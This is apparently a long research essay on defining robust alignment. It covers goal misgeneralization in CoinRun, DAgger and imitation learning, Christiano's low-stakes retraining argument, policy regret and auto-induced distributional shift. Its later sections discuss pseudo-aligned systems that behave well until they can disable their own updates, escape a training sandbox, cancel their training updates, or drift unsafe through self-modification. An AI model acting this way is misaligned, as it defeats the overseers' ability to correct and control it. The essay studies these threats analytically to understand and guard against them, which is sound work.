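An environment e consists of a starting state, rules for how the state changes after each action, and rules for what the agent observes. Let μ be a distribution over environments that the evaluator chooses before looking at the system. A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run, and R(τ) is the base reward it adds up to. The score of a policy is

J(π) = E_{e ~ μ} [ E_{τ ~ (π, e)} [ R(τ) ] ].

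J(π) is the total reward the policy π earns in a run, averaged over many runs, each in a randomly drawn environment. A system passes if its policy regret, max J(π′) − J(π), is zero or close to it. When the base return is the measure of success, this standard is the same as performative optimality.

An evaluator who specifies environments instead of inputs has to state the assumptions from which the distribution map follows, and other people can check them. Environments can also have memory, which the basic performative framework lacks.

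### Why the visited states may depend on the policy

The distribution of situations that caused the circularity is still there. For a task of T steps, define

d(s) = (1/T) × [P(s₁ = s) + P(s₂ = s) + … + P(s_T = s)],

where the probabilities come from running π in e. This is the state-visitation distribution, the share of its time that the policy spends in each state. (With discounting, later steps get less weight.) If the reward depends only on the state, the expected return is T times the average of B(s) over d.

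So d still depends on the policy, but it now describes what the policy did rather than the test it faced. The positions in a chess tournament also depend on how the players play, but this doesn't make the results circular, because the organizers fix the rules and the pairings.

In the three-agent example, scoring every policy on agent 2's d would hide agent 2's regret of 40, as performative stability does. J scores each policy on its own d, so an agent can't improve its score by avoiding a situation unless avoiding it is also better under the base objective.

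Evaluation remains expensive, because every policy still needs its own runs or a good simulation.

The verdict on the three agents depends on how often N is open in the test environments:

| Agent | Regret, N always closed | Regret, N open in 1% of environments | Regret, N always open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 2 fail if N is open and pass if it is closed, while agent 3 passes in both cases. Two evaluators who disagree about agent 1 must therefore disagree about whether N will be open, which is a question about the world rather than the agent. The middle column is less reassuring because averaging over environments can make a serious but rare failure look negligible.

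### Goal misgeneralization and CoinRun

The best-known experiments on learned objectives use this environment-based setup. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay competent in a changed environment but pursue the wrong goal there. To separate this from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of a trajectory:

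p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | m) η(m), summed over mechanical rules m that have no goal.

Here η is a prior, the weight each reward function or rule gets in advance. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average over the trajectories it produces there. In a grid world small enough to compute the sums, the probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route.

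The definition leaves open what "low" reward means. Agent 2 earns 10 both in training and afterwards, so its reward does not look low against its own past record. It counts as low only in comparison with what the best available policy would earn, which is the comparison regret uses.

Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiment in CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles between them kill the character on contact. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 given only for reaching the coin. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand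 end.

The coin had always lain next to a wall, so the agents might have learned to go to the wall rather than to run right. To test this, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The agent's critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of one trained system had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, which is awkward for any definition that refers to a single learned objective.

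More varied training environments helped. Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for the coin far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only on the standard levels generalized correctly when it continued learning in the changed levels without reward information. This method requires access to the changed levels, which developers may not have before deployment.

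The 2% figure does not hold for other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the true goal and the stand-in lead to different behavior. In two of the games, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept pursuing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third game, a share of 1% was enough to prevent this.

### Rare environments and worst-case regret

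Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove why rare environments are a problem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels can separate the true goal from a proxy, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training may produce it. If the share of separating levels in deployment is β, and a proxy-seeking policy can lose more than C on each, its average loss there can exceed βC.

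They propose minimizing the highest regret over all levels instead of maximizing the average return. In their setting the policy observes which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy within ε of this ideal has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels. Agents 1 and 2 in the table above would fail this standard if N is open in any environment on the list, however rarely that environment occurs.

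In practice, an adversary has to find the levels with high regret during training. The strongest adversary in the experiments, which had the exact best return for each level, prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was a separating one. Without the exact best return, regret is hard to estimate. In a game with keys and chests, the same kind of adversary used the best return seen so far instead and did worse than random levels. The theorem's guarantee holds however rare the separating levels are, but only if the list of environments includes them. If none existed at the start, the adversary could help only if its edits to existing levels created some.

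### Training environments or the actual decision process

John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, first author on the paper that defined robust alignment, disagreed in an online exchange about which environments belong on the list. Hubinger had called an objective outer aligned if its optimal policies are aligned with what people want. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of rewards, and they disagreed about what that expectation is taken over.

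Wentworth defined optimality over the training distribution. If a trained policy behaves badly once deployed, either it wasn't optimal in training, because the optimizer was imperfect, or it was optimal, and the failure counts as outer because an optimal policy is misaligned. Under this definition, a system can't learn the wrong goal if its objective is fine and training fully optimizes it. Wentworth used human evolution as an illustration. Wanting birth control didn't reduce our ancestors' number of offspring, because birth control wasn't available, so he attributed the desire's present effect on reproduction to the difference between the ancestral and modern environments.

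Hubinger replied that he had meant an expectation over all data, including deployment data. In reinforcement learning, this means the actual Markov decision process, the environment defined by its states, actions, transition rules and rewards. Wentworth objected that even unlimited data from two sources does not determine their proportions, and that a mixture with 25% training data can have a different optimum from one with 98%. Hubinger answered that a perfect predictor is right on every data point, whatever the proportions. Wentworth pointed out that this holds only if identical inputs always have the same correct answer. For example, two patients can have identical scans when only one has cancer, and the best prediction then depends on how common each case is.

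For agents, Hubinger's position survives this objection, because the deployment process settles the proportions. It amounts to scoring policies by J with μ taken from deployment. The two readings divide the blame differently in the three-agent example. N was closed in training, so all three agents were optimal there, and on Wentworth's reading the training setup is at fault for agents 1 and 2. On Hubinger's reading, the base objective would have led to the right choice with N open, and the fault lies in what the agents learned. (Wentworth accepted that one can separate the choice of a good reward from robustness to new environments, which removes much of the dispute.)

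The definition can still be circular through μ, because the environments a system meets may depend on its policy. For example, developers tend to give more tools and wider access to a system that did well in tests. The remedy is to start the environment before the developers decide what access to give, and to include how they decide in the environment's rules. Taken to the limit, this leaves a single environment, the whole world with the system in it.

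### Every possible environment

One could use all environments instead of choosing a distribution μ. Edouard Harris suggested this in a comment on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a post in which Abram Demski asks whether an AI's intent should mean the objective it pursues internally or the one its behavior suggests. Harris proposed exposing the agent to every environment the laws of physics allow and recording what it does in each. Any objective consistent with all of these actions counts as a valid learned objective. An ordinary experiment covers only some environments, so more objectives are consistent with its results.

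Harris relied on a result about inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behavior. An experimenter who can vary the environment's rules at will can recover an optimal agent's reward function, apart from its zero point and its unit of measurement. A small extension of the three-agent example shows how. Add a third situation, P, and fix the scale by setting the learned payoffs at 1 in O and 3 in P. Let x be the unknown learned payoff in N. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between ten steps in O and a lottery that leads to P with probability q and otherwise to N. The agent is indifferent when

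3q + x(1 − q) = 1.

If the agent's choice flips at q = ⅓, then x = 0. Agents 2 and 3 would both flip there, although neither ever enters N when left alone. The experimenter can then compare x with the base payoff in N, which is 5 for agent 2 and −1 for agent 3.

The test therefore reveals an error that the agent's own choices would have hidden, and it requires no assumption about which environments are likely. But the theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions that stay the same across environments. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which trained networks don't. If an agent makes mistakes in some environments, its behavior may fit only a constant objective, which is consistent with any behavior.

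Harris later concluded that he had swapped the labels "behavioral objective" and "inner objective". The full set of experiments identifies a behavioral objective, and an inner objective may be visible only in some environments, much as people who want to be happy often act against that wish. He then held that we should speak of an inner objective only relative to a set of environments. That seems logically right to me, but it loses the proposal's main advantage, because someone again has to choose the set.

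### The boundary between agent and environment

Both the formula and Harris's test assume that one can move the same agent from one environment to another. A commenter on Demski's post objected that no agent exists apart from its surroundings, so any line between them is part of our description and not of the world. Harris agreed that the line is a useful fiction, but argued that we still have to draw it because otherwise we can't say whose objective we are talking about. How much of a problem the fiction causes depends on what lies near the line.

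Users who adapt cause little trouble for the formula. Suppose a reader's interest in a topic grows with every article a recommender shows. The evaluator adds the reader's interests to the state and the growth to the rules of change, and the adaptation becomes an ordinary consequence of the agent's actions. The runs have to be long enough for it to show, and the agent usually can't observe the interests directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of their guarantee for such partly hidden environments, with an allowance for regret that no single policy could avoid. If people respond to a published rule, as loan applicants may, one can treat publication as the agent's first action. The difficulty lies in finding out how people respond. (Whether the reward should follow their old or their new preferences is a separate question, which a better model of the users does not answer.)

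Specifying the environment is harder when it contains copies of the agent. Suppose two copies share a server, and each can send light or heavy requests. In this invented example, each earns 3 if both send light requests and 2 if both send heavy ones. If only one sends heavy requests, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. If the policy is to always send heavy requests, an evaluator who treats the other copy as a fixed part of the environment calculates a regret of zero, because switching to light requests would lower the return from 2 to 1. But a new policy would run in both copies, and if both sent light requests, each would earn 3, so the regret would be 1.

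Adding detail to the environment doesn't settle which figure is right, because the copy's behavior changes with the policy even though none of the agent's actions affect the copy. The evaluator has to redraw the boundary between agent and environment so that all the copies count as one agent acting in several places. This works for exact copies, but it is unclear how to treat a copy that someone has trained a little further, which is partly the same agent and partly a separate one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into their framework either.

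An agent that can alter itself is the hardest case, although memory alone is manageable. If an agent keeps notes in a file, the file is part of the state, writing to it is an action, and the policy is the rule for using whatever the file contains. The same approach fails for the weights, the numbers in the network that determine the agent's behavior. If the weights are part of the environment, the agent is only the hardware that runs them, which is the same for every agent, so there are no different policies to compare.

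The score can still be used if one ranks starting weights instead of policies. Let J(w₀) be the expected base return when the world starts with weights w₀ in the machine, including the effects of every later change to them. Regret is then well defined, and an agent that rewrites itself into something harmful gets a low score. Harris's test is harder to apply, because if the agent changes its weights in some environments and not in others, the experimenter is no longer observing one agent throughout, and the recorded choices need not come from a common objective. With a richer environment model, one can therefore evaluate how well things go after the system starts running, but not identify which of its successive versions has the learned objective that was supposed to agree with the base objective.

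## Retraining on whatever distribution results

Evaluators have to choose test environments in advance and may leave out the ones that matter. Developers can instead deploy the system, see which situations it gets into, supply the right answers for those situations and retrain it. The repeated risk minimization described earlier also retrains on the resulting data, but the concern here is how much goes wrong before each correction takes effect, rather than whether the process converges.

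### Why small errors compound

In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert, such as a human driver, from recorded demonstrations. Suppose the trained learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encountered, and then drives by itself for T steps. One mistake can take it to a position that isn't in the recordings, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let the error rate be ε at every step, and suppose the learner never recovers. A first mistake at step t then spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected extra cost is at most

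ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. If the errors cluster early in the task, the cost can be higher. The general bound in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost and π* is the expert's policy. They cite examples in which the cost really does grow quadratically. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and no recovery, a learner spends about 4.9 of 100 steps off course on average. In a task of 200 steps it spends 18.8, almost four times as many. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

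Plain copying can do better than this bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyzes learners that minimize logarithmic loss on n demonstrations by a deterministic expert. If the expert's policy is one of |Π| candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much the learner's complete runs differ from the expert's. T does not appear on the right-hand side. Roughly speaking, the chance that a run departs from the expert's need not grow with its length, and since a departure costs at most T, the total cost grows only linearly. The quadratic bound starts from an error rate per step, which gives longer runs more chances to go wrong.

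### DAgger

Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that collects the expert's answers in the states the learner itself reaches.

1. Train a first policy on the expert's own runs.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
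5. Repeat from step 2 for N rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert may also choose the action at a randomly selected share β of the steps, with β falling towards zero over the rounds. This keeps bad early policies from filling the data with states that a better policy would never visit.

The guarantee comes from online learning. In each round, a policy's loss is its disagreement with the expert on the states that the current policy visited. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight over all N rounds, and let γ_N be the learner's average regret relative to that policy. The policies that DAgger produces, each scored on its own states, have an average loss of at most ε_N + γ_N, ignoring a small extra term for the steps the expert took. At least one of these policies must do no worse than the average, so if γ_N shrinks to zero, some policy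 has a loss at most slightly above ε_N on the states it produces, without anyone having to predict those states.

A low rate of disagreement still has to translate into a low cost. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states. The proof hands control from the expert to the learner one step at a time, and each handover adds at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost is of order εT. If a mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the bound is of order εT² again.

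The theorem also requires an expert who can label any state the learner reaches. Some available policy has to agree with the expert across all the batches, or ε_N will be large. The loss must be bounded and strongly convex, unless another algorithm with vanishing regret does the training. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, or to (uT)² if each round yields only a few runs.

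Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A human player supplied the correct steering. A controller trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of training data per round. After five rounds its controller almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so this test shows how well DAgger works when mistakes do little lasting harm.

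### Language-model agents and the quality of the correction

Errors can compound in the same way when a language model works through a long task, because each turn adds to the history it reads next. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small student models to fix software bugs. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher acted, chosen at random, with the teacher acting less often over time. The student always trained on what the teacher would have done. On a benchmark of real software issues, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3%, compared with 22.9% after training on the teacher's runs alone. These figures are mainly useful for comparing the training methods.

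They also measured how far the student diverged from the teacher in states the student reached by itself. Training on the teacher's runs first reduced this divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10, but more training raised it again to about 0.126, as would be expected if the student's fit to the teacher's states improved while its fit to its own states got worse. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

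Low divergence can also mislead. *ATOD* (2026), which studies a related training method, points out that late in an episode both models read a history written by the student, which may already contain errors. They may agree about what to do even when the episode can no longer succeed.

Retraining an agent on the right states can still fail if the feedback there is poor. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and the teacher scores each token it produces. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested whether such students fail because they drift into states that the teacher cannot handle. They let the teacher take over from the states where the two models disagreed most. From those states, the teacher finished 44.2% of household tasks and the student 39.9%. In a shopping environment, the teacher finished 10.2% and the student 6.1%, and in science experiments 27.5%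 and 18.6%. Because the teacher did better in all three, drift cannot be the whole problem, but it may well be part of it, since the teacher still failed more often than not.

Zhao and Yu blame the scores, because the teacher rates each token without seeing how the episode ends, and one more search usually looks reasonable at the time. Students trained on these scores ran out of turns in a third or more of their test episodes. Students ran out of turns about half as often when the teacher had already been trained to score as it would after seeing one of its own successful continuations. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) similarly criticizes DAgger for assuming that experts are reliable and that states can be judged locally. Its method uses the whole run to locate the mistake.

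### Christiano's low-stakes argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that in low-stakes situations, developers can retrain an AI system on new data instead of predicting how its distribution will shift. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so we care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people.

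Formally, a system receives inputs x₁, …, x_T and produces outputs y₁, …, y_T. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Two numbers describe the stakes:

- ρ is the largest difference that one output can make to Uₜ.
- k is the delay in training, meaning that developers can train on everything up to step t before the decision at step t + k.

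The aim is a total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned system would have achieved.

The argument for k = 1 compares the actual outputs yₜ with the outputs yₜ* that an aligned system would have chosen at the same points. By definition, Uₜ(yₜ) assumes aligned behavior from step t + 1 onwards, so it equals Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*). The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the total shortfall is the sum of the losses at each step:

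shortfall = Σ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

This is the regret of an online learner whose reward at each step is Uₜ. For convex losses, gradient descent keeps such regret to order ρ√T. Ignoring constants, if ρ is 1 and the system makes 10,000 decisions, the shortfall is about 100, or 0.01 per decision. After a million decisions it is 1,000, or 0.001 per decision. The system may do badly for a while after its inputs shift, but retraining restores its performance and keeps the total shortfall small, whether or not the system caused the shift.

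Ross and colleagues' proof has the same structure, with the expert in place of the aligned system and u in place of ρ. Both arguments depend on a limit to the damage that one bad decision can do when good decisions follow it.

Christiano concludes that under low stakes the remaining problem is to find a good objective, which is roughly what others call outer alignment. Uₜ has to include every later effect of an output, including its effect on later inputs, and nobody can compute it exactly. Because some consequences take years to appear, he asks only that the system do as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what is known at the time. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, he argues that the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find, and that the experiments he knows of broadly fit the theory. He proposes solving the low-stakes part of alignment first,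 separately from handling catastrophes. Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous, since a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Christiano's regret includes later effects because Uₜ does. Standard regret in online learning leaves them out. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain why this matters when the environment reacts. A player chooses actions X₁, X₂, … and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 in each round. The loss function fₜ may depend on all the actions so far. Compared with always playing some fixed action y, and averaged over the player's random choices,

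ordinary regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min Σ fₜ(y, …, y),

where each minimum runs over y. Ordinary regret imagines that the environment responds to the player's actual history while the player secretly plays y. Policy regret compares the player with what would have happened if it had played y from the beginning. The two are equal if past actions have no effect on losses. When they do have an effect, ordinary regret "does not admit any natural interpretation", in the words of *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018).

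A player can lower its ordinary regret by increasing its own losses. Suppose that after a certain action, the environment always imposes the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player does then. A player that repeats this action incurs the maximum loss in every round after the first, but its ordinary regret hardly grows, because every alternative would have incurred the same loss on the same history.

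Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every reactive environment. Any algorithm has some action y that it plays first with probability p > 0. Suppose the environment imposes no loss in the first round, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and no loss otherwise. The player's expected loss is about pT, while a player that always chose a different action would have lost nothing, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. Ordinary regret is zero, because no round's loss depends on the action taken in that round.

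The outlook is better if the environment has a limited memory, so that losses depend only on the current action and the m before it. Arora and colleagues divide the T rounds into blocks of length τ, longer than m. The player repeats one action throughout each block and learns only from the block's average loss. If the underlying algorithm has an ordinary regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

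τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret from learning only once per block. The second covers the m rounds at the start of each block in which the environment is still reacting to earlier actions, and the third covers an incomplete last block. If R(J) grows like √J, the best block length is of order T^(1/3) and policy regret grows like T^(2/3), as it does for the bandit problem mentioned earlier. With T = 1,000,000, m = 1 and constants set to 1, blocks of 100 rounds give a bound of about 20,000, or 2% of the maximum loss. The bound compares the agent only with the best fixed action, and a more flexible strategy might do much better.

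### The three agents under retraining

Suppose that overseers now watch what each agent does in the three-agent example from the introduction. When the base payoff in a situation differs from the payoff an agent's learned objective assigns, the overseers correct that objective in one step.

| Agent | Loss if N can be left | Loss if N cannot be left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

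Agent 1 switches to N and receives −1 in the first step. If it can return to O after the correction, it earns 1 in each of the remaining nine steps, for a return of 8 instead of 10. If N has no exit, the correction comes just as soon but changes nothing, and agent 1 ends with −10. This is the situation in Arora and colleagues' impossibility proof. Agent 1's ordinary regret in N is zero, for the same reason that it counted as performatively stable, but its policy regret is 20.

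Agent 2 stays in O, so the overseers never see an error to correct, and it still loses 40.

Exploration would help agent 2, because one visit to N would reveal a payoff of 5. Christiano assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, and a bandit algorithm tries every option. An expert who already knew about N could also label staying in O as a mistake, as DAgger allows, but retraining was supposed to make such knowledge of unvisited situations unnecessary.

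### Irreversible actions

Exploring N is dangerous if the agent cannot leave it. Trying N would gain 40 in agent 2's task and lose 20 in agent 1's, and an agent cannot tell the two tasks apart using data from O. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives a simpler version of this, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that can learn which is which only by trying them cannot guarantee a good result.

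The most serious objection to relying on retraining is that some actions cause irreversible harm, which is what many people fear most from advanced AI. Christiano's argument does not answer this objection because it excludes such actions by assumption. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), there is still little theoretical work on irreversible harm.

One reply is that an agent can learn without trying everything. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let an agent that reaches an unfamiliar state ask a mentor to show it what to do there. They prove that both the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions can grow more slowly than T, even when some errors are permanent and the agent never gets a fresh start. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues,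 because the mentor provides information the agent could otherwise get only by taking the risk.

If the agents in the example can see that N has opened, their first state is already unfamiliar, so both would ask a mentor. A mentor who knows the payoffs would tell agent 1 to stay and agent 2 to go. If the agents cannot see that N has opened, agent 2 may never have a reason to ask.

The theorem assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and that the agent can measure this similarity perfectly. Plaut calls perfect measurement unrealistic, and an experiment he reports in CoinRun suggests that the assumption matters. In levels where the coin had moved, several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step. It worked because running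 to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, so an agent that has wandered for a while can still ask in time. Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent might avoid asking. He intends the method as part of training, to produce agents that are uncertain about their objective and so have a reason to ask.

### Training to step t, deployment at step t + 1

A reply on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, argues that continued training does very little to reduce the worry about learned objectives, though some people have hoped it would. At any moment, a system that learns online has trained on steps 1 to t and is acting at step t + 1. It is therefore no less likely to be pseudo-aligned than a system that trained for t steps and then went into use. Developers can correct it after step t + 1, but they can also try to correct an ordinary deployed system, and a catastrophe is by definition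 something that later correction cannot undo. The reply adds that online learning may be more dangerous than ordinary training, which usually takes place in a sandbox, closed off from the outside world.

The equivalence is correct but does not refute Christiano, because his bound allows the system to be pseudo-aligned at many steps, provided each bad decision does little damage and correction follows. The dispute is over how much damage a system can do in one step, or in the k steps before retraining takes effect. A system that pursues a different objective and predicts that bad behavior will lead to correction might behave well until it can disable its own updates. Low average losses up to that point would be poor evidence that the stakes are low.

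In an online discussion of deceptive systems, one participant argued that such a system defects because of a distribution shift, from a situation in which it cannot escape to one in which it can. David Krueger, first author of the paper on auto-induced distributional shift discussed in the introduction, replied that he had in mind a system that breaks out during training. At first, the only changes are that the system becomes more capable and perhaps that it covertly influences its surroundings. Once it acts on its plan, the distribution does shift, but the system causes that shift, and the developers never decided to deploy the system.

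His scenario undermines a safeguard that the division into steps seems to offer. Developers might plan to keep the stakes low by retraining the system in a sandbox and releasing it only after it has done well there. But if the system can escape the sandbox, it can raise the stakes before release. Hubinger and colleagues' definition still covers this case, because the future data it refers to include data from further training. However, the developers would have to show before each round of training, not only before release, that the current system can't escape.

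### Whether feedback still changes the agent's goals

Correction also fails if it doesn't change the system's goals. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo expects highly capable systems to keep learning during deployment. Their goals may change easily in response to rewards, since such systems should learn quickly from few examples, but their beliefs may change more easily than their goals. After a penalty, a system may learn only that people tend to notice that kind of misbehavior, and still want to misbehave when people won't notice. Ngo compares this with humans, who learn quickly but often keep deep-seated drives despite much negative reinforcement.

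If a system's goals change easily and it still causes a bad outcome, Ngo attributes the outcome mainly to the rewards given during deployment and calls this an online outer alignment failure. If the goals are robust, he attributes it to earlier rewards or to the tendencies that training gave the system. He asks whether the label should apply when changing the goals takes 10, 1,000 or 100,000 gradient steps, and answers that it describes a spectrum. Christiano's distinction can supply a boundary based on whether better feedback could have changed the goals before a catastrophe.

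In the three-agent example, if N has an exit but correction takes c steps, agent 1 loses 2c. With c = 10, it loses 20, the same as if N had no exit. So a reversible environment helps only if the agent's goals change quickly enough for it to turn back.

A commenter on Ngo's post objected that a system capable enough to be frightening would escape feedback by altering its training process to cancel the updates. Another noted that Ngo describes updates as something that happens to the system, whereas much depends on how the system responds to them. Both objections concern Christiano's assumption that AI systems cannot corrupt their training.

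Goals that change easily are an advantage only if the feedback is good. This is a practical concern for agents that learn in use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares the safety of models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. Safety declined in every model tested, and the decline built up over successive rounds. As in DAgger, the models were retrained on the distribution that their own behavior produced, but no expert labeled the data.

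An agent can also change while its weights stay fixed, by rewriting its memory, its stored skills or the rules that control it. *SEABench* (2026) uses the term "endogenous misalignment" for losses of safety that persist through such updates. In one of its cases, an agent that had updated itself disclosed access information unnecessarily, while a matched agent without updates kept it private. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) notes that such agents have shown gains mainly on static benchmarks, and it tests them on sequences of tasks in which the topic, the workflow or the environment changes. These changes come from the benchmark's design, so the tests measure adaptation to external shift. An agent could do well on them and still respond badly to changes it causes itself.

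## Removing the incentive to change the inputs

Retraining corrects a system after its inputs have shifted. Developers can also try to remove the system's incentive to shift them. The situations it meets would still depend on its policy, but it would not favor a policy because of the situations that policy leads to. A thermometer, for example, slightly changes the temperature of the water it measures, but it doesn't do so to get an easier reading. If learned systems affected their inputs only in this way, the circularity in the definition of robust alignment might do little harm.

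### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues, who introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift, distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve measured performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, training would lead the learner to behave that way more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed.

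The click-predicting recommender from the introduction has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. If training adjusts the recommender only according to the click it has just predicted, its effect on who visits next week does not influence the adjustment, and the incentive stays hidden. Developers often rely on this without thinking about it. This is risky because a change in the training method can reveal the incentive even if the score stays the same.

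It is hard to tell from behavior whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive if the task is too difficult. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed. They used these tests mainly to study meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts how an inner loop learns. Their main example, population-based training, runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

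### Two small tests

In the prediction test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0. The paper's introduction and its methods number them in opposite orders, so they are called the lever and the target here. If the program's prediction for the lever is above 0.5, the target is 0 in the next round. Otherwise, the target has variance σ². The intended solution is to predict 0 for both.

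Predicting just over 0.5 for the lever increases the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and reduces it by σ² in the next round. So whenever σ² is above 0.25, a program can lower its long-run loss by making a worse prediction now. Ordinary gradient descent moves each prediction toward the number just observed, without accounting for the effect on the next round. Programs trained this way passed the test, but with population-based training and a large population, they often failed it.

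The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, which it cannot observe. Its reward at each step is:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ and lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent's updates count only the current reward. An agent trained as intended should then defect, and defecting counts as passing the test. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice an agent makes now to improve its later situation.

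Agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method learned to defect when there was no outer loop. Many of them cooperated when population-based training was used as the outer loop, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

### How selection reveals an incentive that the learner's updates ignore

Population-based training ranks the agents by their reward at the last step of each interval. That reward depends partly on the agent's previous move, so a consistent cooperator scores 0 and a consistent defector scores −½. Each agent's own updates push it toward defection, but selection keeps copying the agents that still cooperate. Selection happens more often when intervals are short, and a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent.

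Cooperation also appeared when T = 1, which this explanation can't account for because the interval then contains no earlier move. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and so receives the better reward. In their example, five agents all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defection, it scores ½, and selection copies it. But a defector receives that higher reward only once. Its next reward is −½, below what the cooperators get, so selection replaces the defectors with cooperators over the following rounds.

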